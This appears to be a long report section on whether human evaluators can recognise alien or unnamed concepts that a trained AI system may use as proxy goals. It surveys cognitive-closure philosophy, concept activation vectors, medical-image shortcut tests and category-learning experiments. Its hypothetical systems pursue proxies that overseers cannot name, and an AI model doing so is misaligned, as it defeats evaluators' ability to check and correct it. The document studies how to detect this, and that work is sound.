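Several philosophers have argued that humans can never understand certain concepts or explanations, and some AI researchers worry that trained systems will use concepts of this kind. If so, an evaluator could not recognise what such a system is pursuing, even with a new word for it or the best possible teacher.

### Arguments for permanent limits

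In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the general thesis that the mind's make-up limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. The argument for it is that a mind can only consider a hypothesis that it can express in concepts it has or could acquire, and its inborn structure restricts which concepts those are. If a true hypothesis requires a concept outside that range, people cannot consider it.

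Having the right concepts might not be enough either. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) calls Fodor's limit semantic and adds three others. A person who has every concept in a hypothesis might still be unable to combine them in the required way (a syntactic limit), never think of the hypothesis when looking at the evidence (abductive), or run out of memory (implementational). The article also distinguishes the limits of individuals from those of societies. Evaluators usually work in teams, so a limit on what one person can hold in mind need not stop them.

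The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which will always elude them. He bases this distinction on biology. As Fodor describes his view, mental faculties develop according to an inborn plan, much as bodily organs do. A child learning to speak already has information about what human languages can be like, and uses what it hears to choose among the grammars this information allows. The child could not learn a grammar outside that range in the same way, though a creature with a different inborn plan might find it easy. The philosopher Colin McGinn writes in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that Chomsky hoped the study of the mind would eventually chart its limits. One of Chomsky's candidates for a mystery was the causation of human behaviour.

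McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. A closed mind may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could be puzzled by physical events, but it would stay puzzled because it could never form the idea of an atom.

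McGinn then argues that people are in this position about consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious states, since the alternative is a miracle. But introspection reveals only the conscious states, not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals only things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain consciousness. People can't infer the property from these observations either, because they form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Explaining physical observations therefore leads only to more physical properties. McGinn concludes that people can never form a concept of the property they need. Greater intelligence would not help as long as they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

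He also distinguishes relative closure, where some other type of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. If a machine uses a concept that people cannot learn, the closure is relative.

### From limits in general to particular concepts

Every mind plausibly has limits, but this does not tell us which concepts lie beyond ours. McGinn accepts this, and before he turns to introspection and perception, he claims only that closure is possible. He considers the long history of failure on the mind–body problem suggestive but inconclusive. To show that people could never learn a particular machine concept, someone would need an argument like his, which examines each way people might acquire the concept and explains why it fails.

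I think such an argument would be harder to make about a machine than about consciousness. Nobody can see a conscious state by looking at a brain, but researchers can see which inputs activate a feature, change those inputs and measure the effect. Limits on the senses also matter less when people have instruments. An infrared camera, for example, turns light that people cannot see into visible colours, and the viewer can then judge what the picture shows. The comparison with monkeys shows that some minds are closed to some concepts, but it does not show that people are in the same position relative to machines, because people, unlike monkeys, can read textbooks and take notes.

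Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object to McGinn's argument. They distinguish being unable to produce a true theory from being unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn needs to show that people cannot produce a true theory of consciousness, but they think his evidence is only about intuition, namely that the link to consciousness still seems mysterious whatever property he imagines finding in the brain. Quantum mechanics is an example of a theory that people can produce without grasping it intuitively. Hardly anyone can make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once, yet physicists have equations that describe such particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry add that rebutting this argument for closure does not show that people can understand everything.

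Their distinction matters for testing AI systems because an evaluator might learn to sort cases by following a procedure that never feels natural. If the evaluator sorts them reliably, the concept is learnable in the sense used here. It is less clear whether the evaluator could also reason with the concept and predict what the system would do next.

Another reply to Fodor is that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts or instruments. A patient can have beliefs about a disease that only a specialist can diagnose, so the patient's own mental abilities don't limit what the patient can think about. This is a good reply to an argument about which beliefs people can have, but it doesn't make a concept learnable in the sense used here, because the specialist still has to sort the cases for the patient.

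### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the idea to AI in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the steps of its internal computation. Like Hewitt and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms.

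Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as "effectively untranslatable" and as fundamentally incomprehensible to people, which leaves open whether a long enough translation could convey them. A concept could be effectively untranslatable just because its translation would be too long for anyone to read, while a fundamentally incomprehensible one would have no usable translation of any length.

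It is also hard to establish that a machine uses such a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three criteria, adapted from earlier work, for saying that a network's activity h(x) on an input x represents a property Z:

- The activity carries enough information about Z, measured as the mutual information I(h(x); Z), for researchers to train a classifier that reads Z off it.
- The network uses this information, so its performance drops when researchers remove it.
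- The network can misrepresent Z. If researchers insert activity from an input that has Z, the network becomes more likely to treat x as having Z too.

Researchers can check these criteria only if they can already tell which inputs have Z. If people cannot apply the concept, the labels would have to come from the network's own activity, which would then carry information about Z by construction. The other two criteria would still be informative, but they would show only that the network relies on some pattern in its activity, not that people could never learn to recognise that pattern in the inputs.

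Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability research may be unable to explain a network if it has many alien concepts that are vital to its behaviour, though they do not claim that such concepts exist. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, gives some reasons to expect them. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people's ways reflect human needs and brains. Unfamiliar concepts may also be more useful for hard tasks, or closer to how the world is, in which case a system would move towards them as it improved.

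The essay predicts this for theoretical physics and mathematics, and for concepts that a system invents for some specialised activity, as people invented "pawn" for chess, but not for everyday objects. A system that must recognise what people call dogs may have no better method than using the features people use. By the same reasoning, a proxy for a goal about everyday objects would be less likely to depend on an alien concept than a proxy for a goal in mathematics, though a proxy need not resemble the intended goal.

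The essay illustrates how alien concepts could defeat interpretability by imagining a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. But those people presumably had much the same mental abilities as people today, who can learn electronics in a few years. The example shows that a large gap in knowledge can make an explanation useless in the short term, but not that there are concepts people cannot learn.

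### Olah's curve

The same essay reproduces a curve by Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the internals of neural networks. The curve, which Hubinger (2019) explains in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, shows how easy models are to interpret as they become stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are hard because they cannot express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Interpretability then improves as the concepts become crisper, until the model reaches roughly human performance. Beyond that point, interpretability falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

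Hubinger was reporting his own understanding of Olah's views, but Olah replied that the account was fairly accurate. Olah was much less confident about the curve. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he asked people not to take it too seriously, because he had drawn it to express a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017. The observations behind it were informal and all concerned vision models. A handwritten-digit recogniser with no hidden layer is easy to understand, while one with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. Larger digit recognisers are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, is noticeably more interpretable, and its successor InceptionV1 is more interpretable still.

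These examples support the dip and the recovery to some extent, but none shows the final fall, where alien concepts are supposed to appear. Olah suggested that the dip might have another cause: the harder-to-interpret models might have overfitted their training data, or they might store several features in overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. The whole trend might also be peculiar to vision, or to the models he had studied. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve applied to language models at all, because tiny language models were fairly easy to interpret while tiny image models were hard. Olah agreed that language models were quite different and thought superposition was the main reason.

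Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post a year later, raised a different problem in the discussion of it. Even if a network uses easy concepts, researchers may be unable to find them. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot recover people's concepts in detail from the wiring and chemistry of the brain, even though other people easily understand many of those concepts. So when researchers fail to interpret a network, they may lack good tools rather than the ability to learn its concepts.

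Olah's own use of "alien" is also milder than the word suggests. When someone asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve, he warned he could only speculate. He thought it must have concepts that human players lack, but hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the final fall to consist of concepts that are extremely useful once learned, but take more and more effort to learn. He had already learned from vision models which features distinguish breeds of dog. On this reading, the curve does not predict a point beyond which learning is impossible.

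Hubinger suggested that the final fall might disappear if the overseer were "amplified", for instance by AI assistants. That might be enough to oversee the system, but if the assistants recognise the alien concept and report their verdicts, the people have still not learned it.

### The case that people can understand anything explicable

Unlike McGinn, the physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. He argues by analogy with computers. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough memory and time. An old laptop may take years to do a calculation that a supercomputer finishes in a minute, but it can still do it. If human minds are universal in a similar way with respect to explanations, a more advanced mind could think faster and remember more, but it could not have an explanation that people were unable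 to understand. This would also answer the comparison with monkeys, since monkeys may lack this universality.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into two principles about AI. The Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge lies within some "explanatory complexity class". The Weak Principle holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, concise explanations, devices for extending memory and other tools for thought.

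Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both principles as conjectures and give no argument that either is true. They also leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class. This gap is serious because an evaluator can't learn anything about a particular system from the principles until someone can work out which class it belongs to and whether people can understand that class. They argue that interpretability research needs some version of the conjecture to succeed, which is a good reason to investigate it but isn't evidence that it is true.

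Their account of explanation provides some indirect support. A network that handles new cases well must have found some regularity in its training data, and a regularity lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every case. So there is something in the network to explain. But they note that a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. A short description helps people only if it is in a form they can use, and a regularity does not guarantee that such a description exists.

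The analogy with computers has a similar weakness. A person who follows a program step by step may get the right output without understanding why the program works. The analogy supports Deutsch's conclusion only if following all the steps eventually leads to understanding, or if there is always an explanation shorter than the steps.

Even if the Weak Principle is true, an evaluator might face an alien concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" in the principle could mean the share of variance explained, but something that explains little of the variance can have a large effect, as the J-space did in the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues. People could understand 95% of a system by that measure and still miss the concept behind its proxy goal.

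### Learnable in principle but too costly

Between these views is the possibility that people could learn a concept, but only with an impractical amount of time or resources. This is not cognitive closure, even if people never learn the concept, because Vlerick and Boudry restrict the term to what human cognition makes impossible in principle.

The main obstacle to sorting cases by a machine's concept is arguably the amount of work involved. A trained network is a finite calculation, so a person with enough paper could in principle carry it out by hand and get the same result. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, this would take roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token of text. At one multiplication a second, without breaks, a single token would take almost 9,000 years. One could object that a person doing this would only be following instructions, not applying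 the concept. That objection leaves open whether there is a shorter method that involves more understanding, and how long people would need to learn it.

Limited memory can also make a concept hard to use. Fodor discusses the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat only about seven unfamiliar items after hearing them once. He uses it to illustrate a limit that comes from how the mind is built rather than from what a person knows, though he does not endorse that explanation of the finding. A notepad removes the limit if there is time to use it. Someone who must compare thirty details of a board position could write them down, but probably not during a fast game.

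Olah's hope for interpretability also allows that understanding a network may take a lot of work. According to Hubinger, Olah imagines translating a network into code that people can understand, although the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers can understand any part of such code if they study it, but an evaluator who needed to understand all of it to judge one case would be no better off than if people could not learn the concept.

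Suppose a concept is a rule with 10,000 conditions, and a trained person needs ten seconds to check each one. Judging a single case takes about 28 hours, so a test with 1,000 cases takes around 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. If humans could not learn the concept at all, no number of people would be enough, but here fourteen people could finish the test in a year. By then, however, the developers may have retrained the system, and the new version may use a different concept.

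In practice, evaluators have deadlines and should expect to meet concepts they cannot learn in the time available. Failed lessons cannot prove that people can never learn a concept. Experiments on whether trained people can learn particular machine features therefore measure what people can learn with a given amount of time and effort. That amount also depends on the precision required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. An evaluator might learn a rough version of a concept in an afternoon. That would be enough if the proxy and the intended goal usually led to different behaviour, but not if they differed only in borderline cases where the rough version is wrong.

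### What each view implies for a proxy goal

Suppose developers train a system to choose practice positions for students of Go. In training, the most instructive positions nearly always contain a pattern of stones that no player has noticed. The system learns to choose positions with this pattern, whether or not they are instructive.

If people can never learn the pattern, evaluators cannot put an informative description of this proxy on their list. They could write "positions with pattern Q", but they could not use that entry to construct a position that has the pattern but is not instructive, or the reverse. Money spent on teaching them the pattern would be wasted. They would need a way to find such positions without recognising the pattern. They might still be able to tell whether a given position is instructive, which is a separate ability.

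If the Strong Principle is true, people could understand some explanation of the pattern, so it is worth looking for one and teaching it. Evaluators could then describe the proxy and design positions to test for it. But the principle sets no limit on how long this would take, and the developers may want to release the system next month. The Weak Principle gives even less assurance, because people might never understand this pattern.

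If people can learn the pattern but only with a lot of effort, the evaluators have to choose among several approaches. They could train a few strong players to recognise it, divide the work among a larger team or settle for a rough version. They could also search for positions in which the system's choices look wrong, without learning the pattern. The best choice depends on how hard the pattern is to learn and how much harm the proxy could do, and the philosophical arguments about permanent limits do not settle either question.

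## The view that a test needs neither the word nor the understanding

On a third view, a missing word or an unlearnable concept may leave gaps in the list of proxies, but it need not prevent the tests. The evaluators in the Go example could not say what pattern their system was looking for, but they could still have tested the system if someone had given them uninstructive positions that contained the pattern.

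### The argument in steps

In a test, an evaluator gives the system inputs, such as pictures, game levels or texts, and judges whether it did what the intended goal called for on each one. Neither the inputs nor the judgements contain the proxy's name, so the lack of a name cannot by itself prevent a test. It only rules out writing the inputs from a short description.

The argument also applies to concepts humans cannot learn, though less securely. The evaluator needs inputs on which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour, but another person or a machine could pick them. The verdict depends on the intended goal, which the developers chose and presumably understand, so the evaluator can often reach it without recognising the proxy. This reasoning is the report's own, though published work supports some of the individual steps.

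An experiment with captioned pictures shows how a test can work where an explanation fails. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption naming an object on each one. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the object or by the caption. To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. All four still did well on cabs, so they had relied mainly on the object. For cucumbers, some had relied on the caption.

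The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People judged correctly which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers answered the question by removing the captions, without having to interpret the network. But they had added the captions themselves, so they knew what to remove.

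Explaining a system's decision is more demanding than testing the system. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that explanations require a vocabulary shared by the system and the person, which is hard to achieve when the system's internal representations do not translate directly into human words. This is a good reason to want new words for explanations, but it does not apply to a test, because the evaluator is checking what the system does and not why.

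Hewitt and colleagues accept that behavioural testing is useful, but object that it gives "insufficient richness" for people to specify their goals and understand future behaviour. This is a real limitation. If a system fails on 200 inputs and nobody can say what those inputs have in common, the evaluator knows not to trust it but can't predict where else it will fail. If the developers retrain it on those inputs, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the retraining removed the proxy or replaced it with a similar one. The failures are still enough reason not to release the system.

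### Defining a concept by examples

To build such a test deliberately, someone has to sort inputs by the concept behind the proxy. Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, a way to do this with examples instead of a definition.

Suppose an analyst is interested in stripes. She collects a set P of pictures that have stripes and a set N of random pictures. She runs them all through the network and records the activity of one layer, which is a list of numbers f(x) for each picture x. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. This means finding a vector v and a number b such that, as far as possible,

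v · f(x) + b > 0 for pictures in P, and v · f(x) + b ≤ 0 for pictures in N.

The concept activation vector, v, points from the activity typical of random pictures towards that typical of striped ones, so a new picture with a high value of v · f(x) probably has stripes. The calculation does not use the word "stripes".

The vector can also show whether the network uses the concept. Let h be the function that turns the layer's activity into the network's score for a class, such as "zebra". The derivative ∇h(f(x)) · v measures how that score changes when the activity moves slightly in the direction of v. Kim and colleagues calculated the share of pictures in a class for which this derivative was positive. With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to a network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts they tried.

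They also used the vectors to sort pictures. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector trained on pictures of chief executives, the top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties, a connection nobody had explicitly built into the network or the classifier.

But all of these concepts already had names, which the researchers could use to find the pictures. For an unnamed concept, someone would have to collect the examples in another way. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a method that groups images without using names and names the groups afterwards. To name a group, a program trains a classifier to recognise the images in it, then chooses whichever of 20,000 common English words the classifier scores highest, even if none of them fits well.

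### Problems with concept vectors

A vector can also be meaningless. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures produces one. To guard against this, they trained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and rejected it if its effect on the network was inconsistent.

A consistent vector may still stand for the wrong thing. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector labelled "striped" may represent both "striped" and "red". In a skin-cancer task, they found that changing which pictures were used as examples without the concept could substantially change what the vector meant. An evaluator who can recognise stripes can look at the highest-ranked pictures and notice if they are all red. People cannot make this check for a concept they cannot learn.

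*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector also depends on which random examples the analyst draws and on chance in the classifier's training. Researchers have since tried a simpler version, which takes the difference between the average activity on the two sets, and a more flexible one, which replaces the single direction with a region that can have a curved boundary.

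Researchers now use concept vectors in language models too. They can add a vector to the model's activity to steer it towards a concept, or measure how active the concept is in a text (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). But the measurements are noisy. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), no single threshold separated tokens that expressed joy from the rest, because many joyful tokens scored no higher than ordinary ones. The clearest signal came from a small number of tokens with very high scores, so an evaluator could use the top scores to find cases that have a feature, but a low score would be poor evidence that a case lacks it.

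People can correct some of these errors by checking the results. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) study networks that diagnose disease from medical images and heart recordings. These networks may rely on artifacts, which are irrelevant features that happen to accompany a diagnosis, such as the rulers that often appear beside malignant skin lesions. Starting from a few images known to contain an artifact, the researchers fit a vector and rank all the other images by it. People then inspect the highest-ranked images and correct their labels, and the researchers refit the vector.

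This procedure can find examples that people missed. Some of the highest-ranked images contained unlabelled rulers or pacemakers. The people who check the images need to recognise the artifact, but they do not need to define it. The method also depends on choosing a suitable layer of the network. For example, only vectors from later layers could detect pacemakers.

### A worked example

Suppose developers train a model to approve correct answers and reject incorrect ones, using 500 examples of each. Most of the correct answers have a feature, U, that has no name, and most of the incorrect answers lack it.

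| Training answers | With U | Without U |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 490 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 490 |

A model that approves every answer with U and rejects every answer without it is right about 490 correct answers and 490 incorrect ones. It scores 980 out of 1,000, or 98%, while a model that has learned the intended goal perfectly scores 100%. Real models make mistakes for many reasons, so a score of 98% would not make most developers suspect a proxy.

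Suppose that an evaluator has 100 correct answers without U and 100 incorrect answers with U. A model that follows U rejects all the correct answers and approves all the incorrect ones, so it scores 0 out of 200, while a model that follows the intended goal scores 200. The evaluator can see this difference without having a word for U or being able to recognise it, as long as the 200 answers are available and the evaluator knows which are correct.

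Even a few such answers would be strong evidence. If a model was right 98% of the time and its errors had nothing to do with U, it would get five of these answers wrong in a row about three times in a billion.

### Why rare exceptions are hard to find

But the training data contain only 20 separating inputs, and someone has to find them. Suppose a person can tell whether an answer has U with 80% accuracy, and she looks through the 500 correct answers for those that lack it. She flags 8 of the 10 that lack U, but she also misjudges 20% of the 490 that have it and flags another 98. Of the 106 answers she flags, only 8 are separating inputs.

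This happens because answers without U are so rare among the correct ones that even a modest error rate on the others produces far more false finds than true ones. If her accuracy is a, the share of flagged answers that truly lack U is

0.02a / (0.02a + 0.98(1 − a)).

She would need an accuracy of 98% for this share to reach one half, and about 99.8% for it to reach 90%. A classifier might do no better, since Nicolson and colleagues report that the linear classifiers behind concept vectors typically reach 80–95% accuracy. At 95%, a classifier would flag about 34 of the 500 correct answers, of which 9 or 10 would lack U.

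The flagged answers still provide some evidence. The model that follows U would get 98 of the 106 right (92%), compared with 392 of the other 394 (99.5%). An evaluator who compared the two scores might suspect a problem. But the flagged answers might simply be harder, and a score of 92% looks much more like ordinary error than a score of 0 does.

A second person could check the 106 flagged answers. If this person was also 80% accurate and made independent errors, about 26 answers would still be flagged, including 6 that truly lacked U. Further checks would remove more of the false flags, but also some of the few real exceptions. But people who find a concept hard to recognise probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second opinion would help less than in this calculation.

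Concept vectors have an additional problem, because U and correctness almost always occur together, with a correlation of 0.96 in the training data. A classifier trained on typical answers with and without U could learn to recognise correctness instead and still classify 98% of them accurately. It would then treat every correct answer as having U, including the 10 that lack it. The evaluator could avoid this by training the classifier only on correct answers, but would first need some examples without U.

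Correlations in the evaluator's data can also make a network appear to use a feature that it never learned to use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network to recognise types of skin lesion from images without an added artificial microscope border. They then examined it with sets of images in which the correlation between the border and melanoma, a skin cancer, rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a standard linear classifier assigned more importance to the border, as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts and diagnoses they considered. Their own method, which considers all of these together, assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. But that method needs labels for each concept, so evaluators would still have to sort examples by U.

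### Making new cases to order

Accurate sorting matters much less if someone can make new cases in which the exceptions are common. Suppose half of a new set of 100 correct answers lack U. The person, still 80% accurate at recognising U, would flag 40 of the 50 answers that lack it and 10 of the 50 that have it. The model that follows U would be right about only 10 of the 50 flagged answers, which is an unmistakable result.

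Pahde and colleagues made cases this way. They trained networks on medical images in which an artifact, such as a timestamp, appeared only with one diagnosis. They then tested the networks on images from every diagnosis with the artifact inserted. The networks did much worse on these images than on clean ones, which showed they had relied on the artifact.

The test can work even if people misdescribe what the network has learned. One of the artifacts was a black circle like the view through a microscope, and the networks responded mainly to its border. Inserting the circle also inserted the border, so the test would have exposed the shortcut even if the researchers had assumed that the networks used the whole circle. The researchers still had to know which artifact to insert.

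Some features, such as the coloured plasters in skin images, are harder to insert because their appearance varies. For these, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposes adding the concept vector directly to the network's internal activity during a test. An evaluator could do the same with U without being able to write an answer that had it. But this would show only how the rest of the network responds to the added vector, not that any real answer would cause the same change in activity. If the vector also represented correctness, the evaluator could not tell whether U or correctness had changed the model's behaviour.

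### Two conditions for a test

The argument for testing without a word for the concept or an understanding of it depends on two conditions, which are again this reference's own reasoning. The first is a supply of inputs that separate U from correctness. If every correct answer in the data had U and every incorrect one lacked it, sorting the answers would produce no exceptions. The evaluator would then need new cases from a different source, made to order, or found by an automated search.

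The other condition is that the evaluator can judge the system's behaviour reliably, which in the test with 200 answers means telling which answers are correct without relying on U. Occasional random mistakes would do little harm. If 10% of the verdicts were wrong, the model that follows U would score about 20 and the model that follows the intended goal about 180. But if the evaluator took U as a sign of correctness, the model that follows U would score 200 and the other would score 0.

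## Whether people can learn concepts they cannot put into words

A test built from examples needs someone or something to sort the cases. If people can learn to sort by a concept they cannot describe, evaluators could sort the cases themselves, even for a proxy that nobody can put into words. The evidence comes from artificial categories in psychology laboratories, from medical images and from chess.

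### Categories without an easy rule

In *Ego depletion interferes with rule-defined category learning but not non-rule-defined category learning*, Minda and Rabi (2015) showed students a series of "crystal balls" and asked whether each belonged to a green or a blue wizard. Each ball was a patch of light and dark stripes, and the patches differed in the spacing and tilt of their stripes. The only help students got was the word "correct" or "incorrect" on the screen after each of their 320 answers.

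For about half of the students, only the spacing mattered, so a rule like "wide stripes are green" was enough. For the others, the answer depended on spacing and tilt together. If we plot each patch as a point, with spacing on one axis and tilt on the other, a diagonal line separates the two wizards' balls. Psychologists call these information-integration categories because the learner has to combine two dimensions.

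Experimenters can state the diagonal rule exactly as x − y > c, where x is a patch's tilt and y is how closely spaced its stripes are, both in suitable units, and c is a constant. But the learner sees stripes rather than numbers, and ordinary language has no good way to say that a patch is more tilted than it is closely striped, so the formula is no use to the learner.

Ashby (2026), *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, gives an example with 600 cases in which the diagonal sorts 99.7% correctly and the best rule using only one dimension sorts 82%. Someone who is consistently right 90% of the time in such a task cannot be using spacing or tilt alone. Ashby reports that when the categories hardly overlap and feedback is immediate, the vast majority of people eventually stop relying on a one-dimensional rule.

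However, people start with a strong preference for simple rules. When they sort freely without feedback, virtually everyone uses a simple rule on every trial. Many people also keep using one when the categories overlap heavily. In two small experiments of this kind, with ten participants in total, sorting by the diagonal was right 69% of the time and sorting by the best simple rule 56%. About 70% of the participants still seemed to be using a simple rule at the end of training, which lasted 2,400 trials in one of the experiments. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, though Ashby notes that other experiments showed the same tendency.

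*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) gives more exact accuracies. Participants categorized rectangles that varied in size and in the density of the green dots filling them. A correct answer produced a high tone, and a wrong answer produced a low tone and a four-second wait. In three experiments with a diagonal boundary between the categories, people who got this feedback immediately averaged 82–84% over the last 100 of 600 trials. Given how the researchers generated the rectangles, the best rule about size alone or density alone would get about 77% in one experiment and 75% in the other two, so the average learner did better than any such rule. The averages exclude the 6 of 65 people who were still below 60% at the end.

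A learner who beats a one-dimensional rule may still be using a rule they can put into words. A two-part rule, such as "category A if the rectangle is neither large nor dense", would get about 89% in two of these experiments if the learner put both cut-offs in the right place. Some learners may have used a rough version of this rule, but it probably was not the usual strategy. Other participants had to learn a category that did follow a two-part rule, with the same kind of rectangles and immediate feedback, and they averaged only 75–76%.

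### A second learning system or a harder task

Psychologists disagree about what these learners have acquired. According to the COVIS theory ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), people learn categories with two systems. With the explicit system, they think up rules and test them, which takes working memory. With the implicit system, they gradually link what they see to the response that earned a reward, without forming a rule. If the theory is right, people can learn a concept through practice without ever having had it in words.

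Ashby, who helped develop COVIS, considers the evidence for multiple category-learning systems overwhelming. People and monkeys learn a one-dimensional rule faster than the same categories rotated to make the boundary diagonal, while pigeons and rats learn both at the same rate. This would make sense if pigeons and rats lacked a well-developed explicit system. Delaying feedback by as little as 2.5 seconds impairs learning of the diagonal categories, but people can learn the one-dimensional rule even with a 10-second delay. A second task that occupies working memory interferes much more with learning the one-dimensional rule than with learning the diagonal categories.

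Minda and Rabi designed their experiment to add to this evidence, but it adds little. Before sorting the crystal balls, half of the students had to write a story without using the letters "a" and "n", which was meant to tire out their self-control. These students then did somewhat worse than the others at learning the simple rule, and about as well at learning the diagonal. But the first difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), and the two effects did not differ significantly when both tasks were analyzed together.

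Critics reply that people have a single system and that the diagonal is just harder, because two dimensions matter instead of one. Some of their evidence comes from experiments with deferred feedback, in which a person answers six times before hearing any tones, then hears all the high tones followed by all the low ones. An earlier experiment found that deferring feedback harmed learning of the diagonal but not of a one-dimensional rule, as COVIS predicts. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky then added a two-part rule and found that deferring feedback harmed learning of it as much as learning of the diagonal. This suggested that the number of dimensions was responsible.

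The two sides had used different pictures, and Edmunds and colleagues found that this affected the results. With simple lines that varied in length and tilt, they got the critics' result, and average accuracy across the two tasks fell from 82% to 71%. With the dotted rectangles, accuracy on the diagonal task fell from 84% to 70%, while accuracy on the two-part rule fell only from 76% to 72%, which was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with the rectangles and got almost the same figures. Neither side can easily explain this, because COVIS does not predict that the choice of picture matters, and a theory based on difficulty does not predict that accuracy will fall more on the diagonal task when both tasks have two dimensions.

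Researchers also disagree about how to tell which strategy a person used. Ashby infers it by fitting different boundaries to the person's answers and seeing which fits best. Edmunds and colleagues chose not to use this method because recent work had shown that it often misclassifies people's strategies. Much of the evidence that people "switch" to a non-verbal strategy depends on this method.

An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute, because learners can sort new cases more accurately than a simple rule allows, whether they use a second system or a complicated rule that they would struggle to explain. In all three experiments with rectangles, people who got deferred feedback on the diagonal averaged 70–71%, which is worse than the best one-dimensional rule. It is unclear whether the delay caused this, since the tones also did not tell people which of the six answers were wrong.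 Either way, anyone who trains people to recognise a machine's concept should tell them after each case whether they were right.

### Cancer patterns learned from feedback

Dotted rectangles are much simpler than most things an evaluator would have to sort. Hegdé (2020) tested a harder case in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, training people with no medical background to detect breast cancer in mammograms. "Deep learning" in the title means that the people learned from labelled examples, much as a neural network does.

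On each trial, a person looked at a mammogram for as long as they liked and said whether it showed cancer. They heard a sound if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. Nobody told them what to look for. The images without cancer came from women whom doctors had called back for further checks, so they were not obviously healthy. Hegdé tested people without feedback before and after the training, using 48 images kept out of it.

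Training continued until a person reached a set standard in at least three consecutive blocks of 48 trials on one day. The standard was a score of at least 1.35 on a measure called d′, which is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of cancers that the person detects, F is the share of cancer-free images in which they wrongly report cancer, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Detecting 75% of the cancers with 25% false alarms gives a d′ of 1.35. All 14 people who completed the main experiment reached that score. They needed 24.7 blocks on average, or nearly 1,200 trials, and the slowest needed 39 blocks. They did about as well on images kept out of training, so they had not just memorised the answers.

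Eye tracking showed that, before training, people tended to look at whatever stood out, such as dense tissue, and often mistook it for cancer. After training, they made fewer small eye movements, answered faster and tended to look at the region radiologists had marked as cancerous, even though many of these regions stood out less.

The success rate of 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it looks. Each of the 14 continued until they reached the standard, and three other people dropped out of the main experiment before reaching it. Hegdé acknowledges that those three might never have reached it. He also chose easy cancers, either masses or tiny calcium deposits, which tend to look clumped or speckled. Other breast cancers are subtler, and the image plays a much smaller part in diagnosing some of them.

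More importantly, radiologists already have words for these patterns. The experiment shows that people can learn a visual concept without hearing it described, but not that they can learn one that has no description. Researchers had earlier trained pigeons to detect cancer in medical images, so this kind of learning evidently does not depend on language.

A description or a pointer may still speed up learning. In a second experiment, 11 people saw each image again after answering, with an outline around the suspicious region, and reached the standard in 14.9 blocks on average. Four others also read the radiologists' diagnosis. Both groups learned faster than people who had only the sound. Hegdé did not assign people to these versions at random, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, people will need more practice to learn a concept when nobody can tell them where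 to look.

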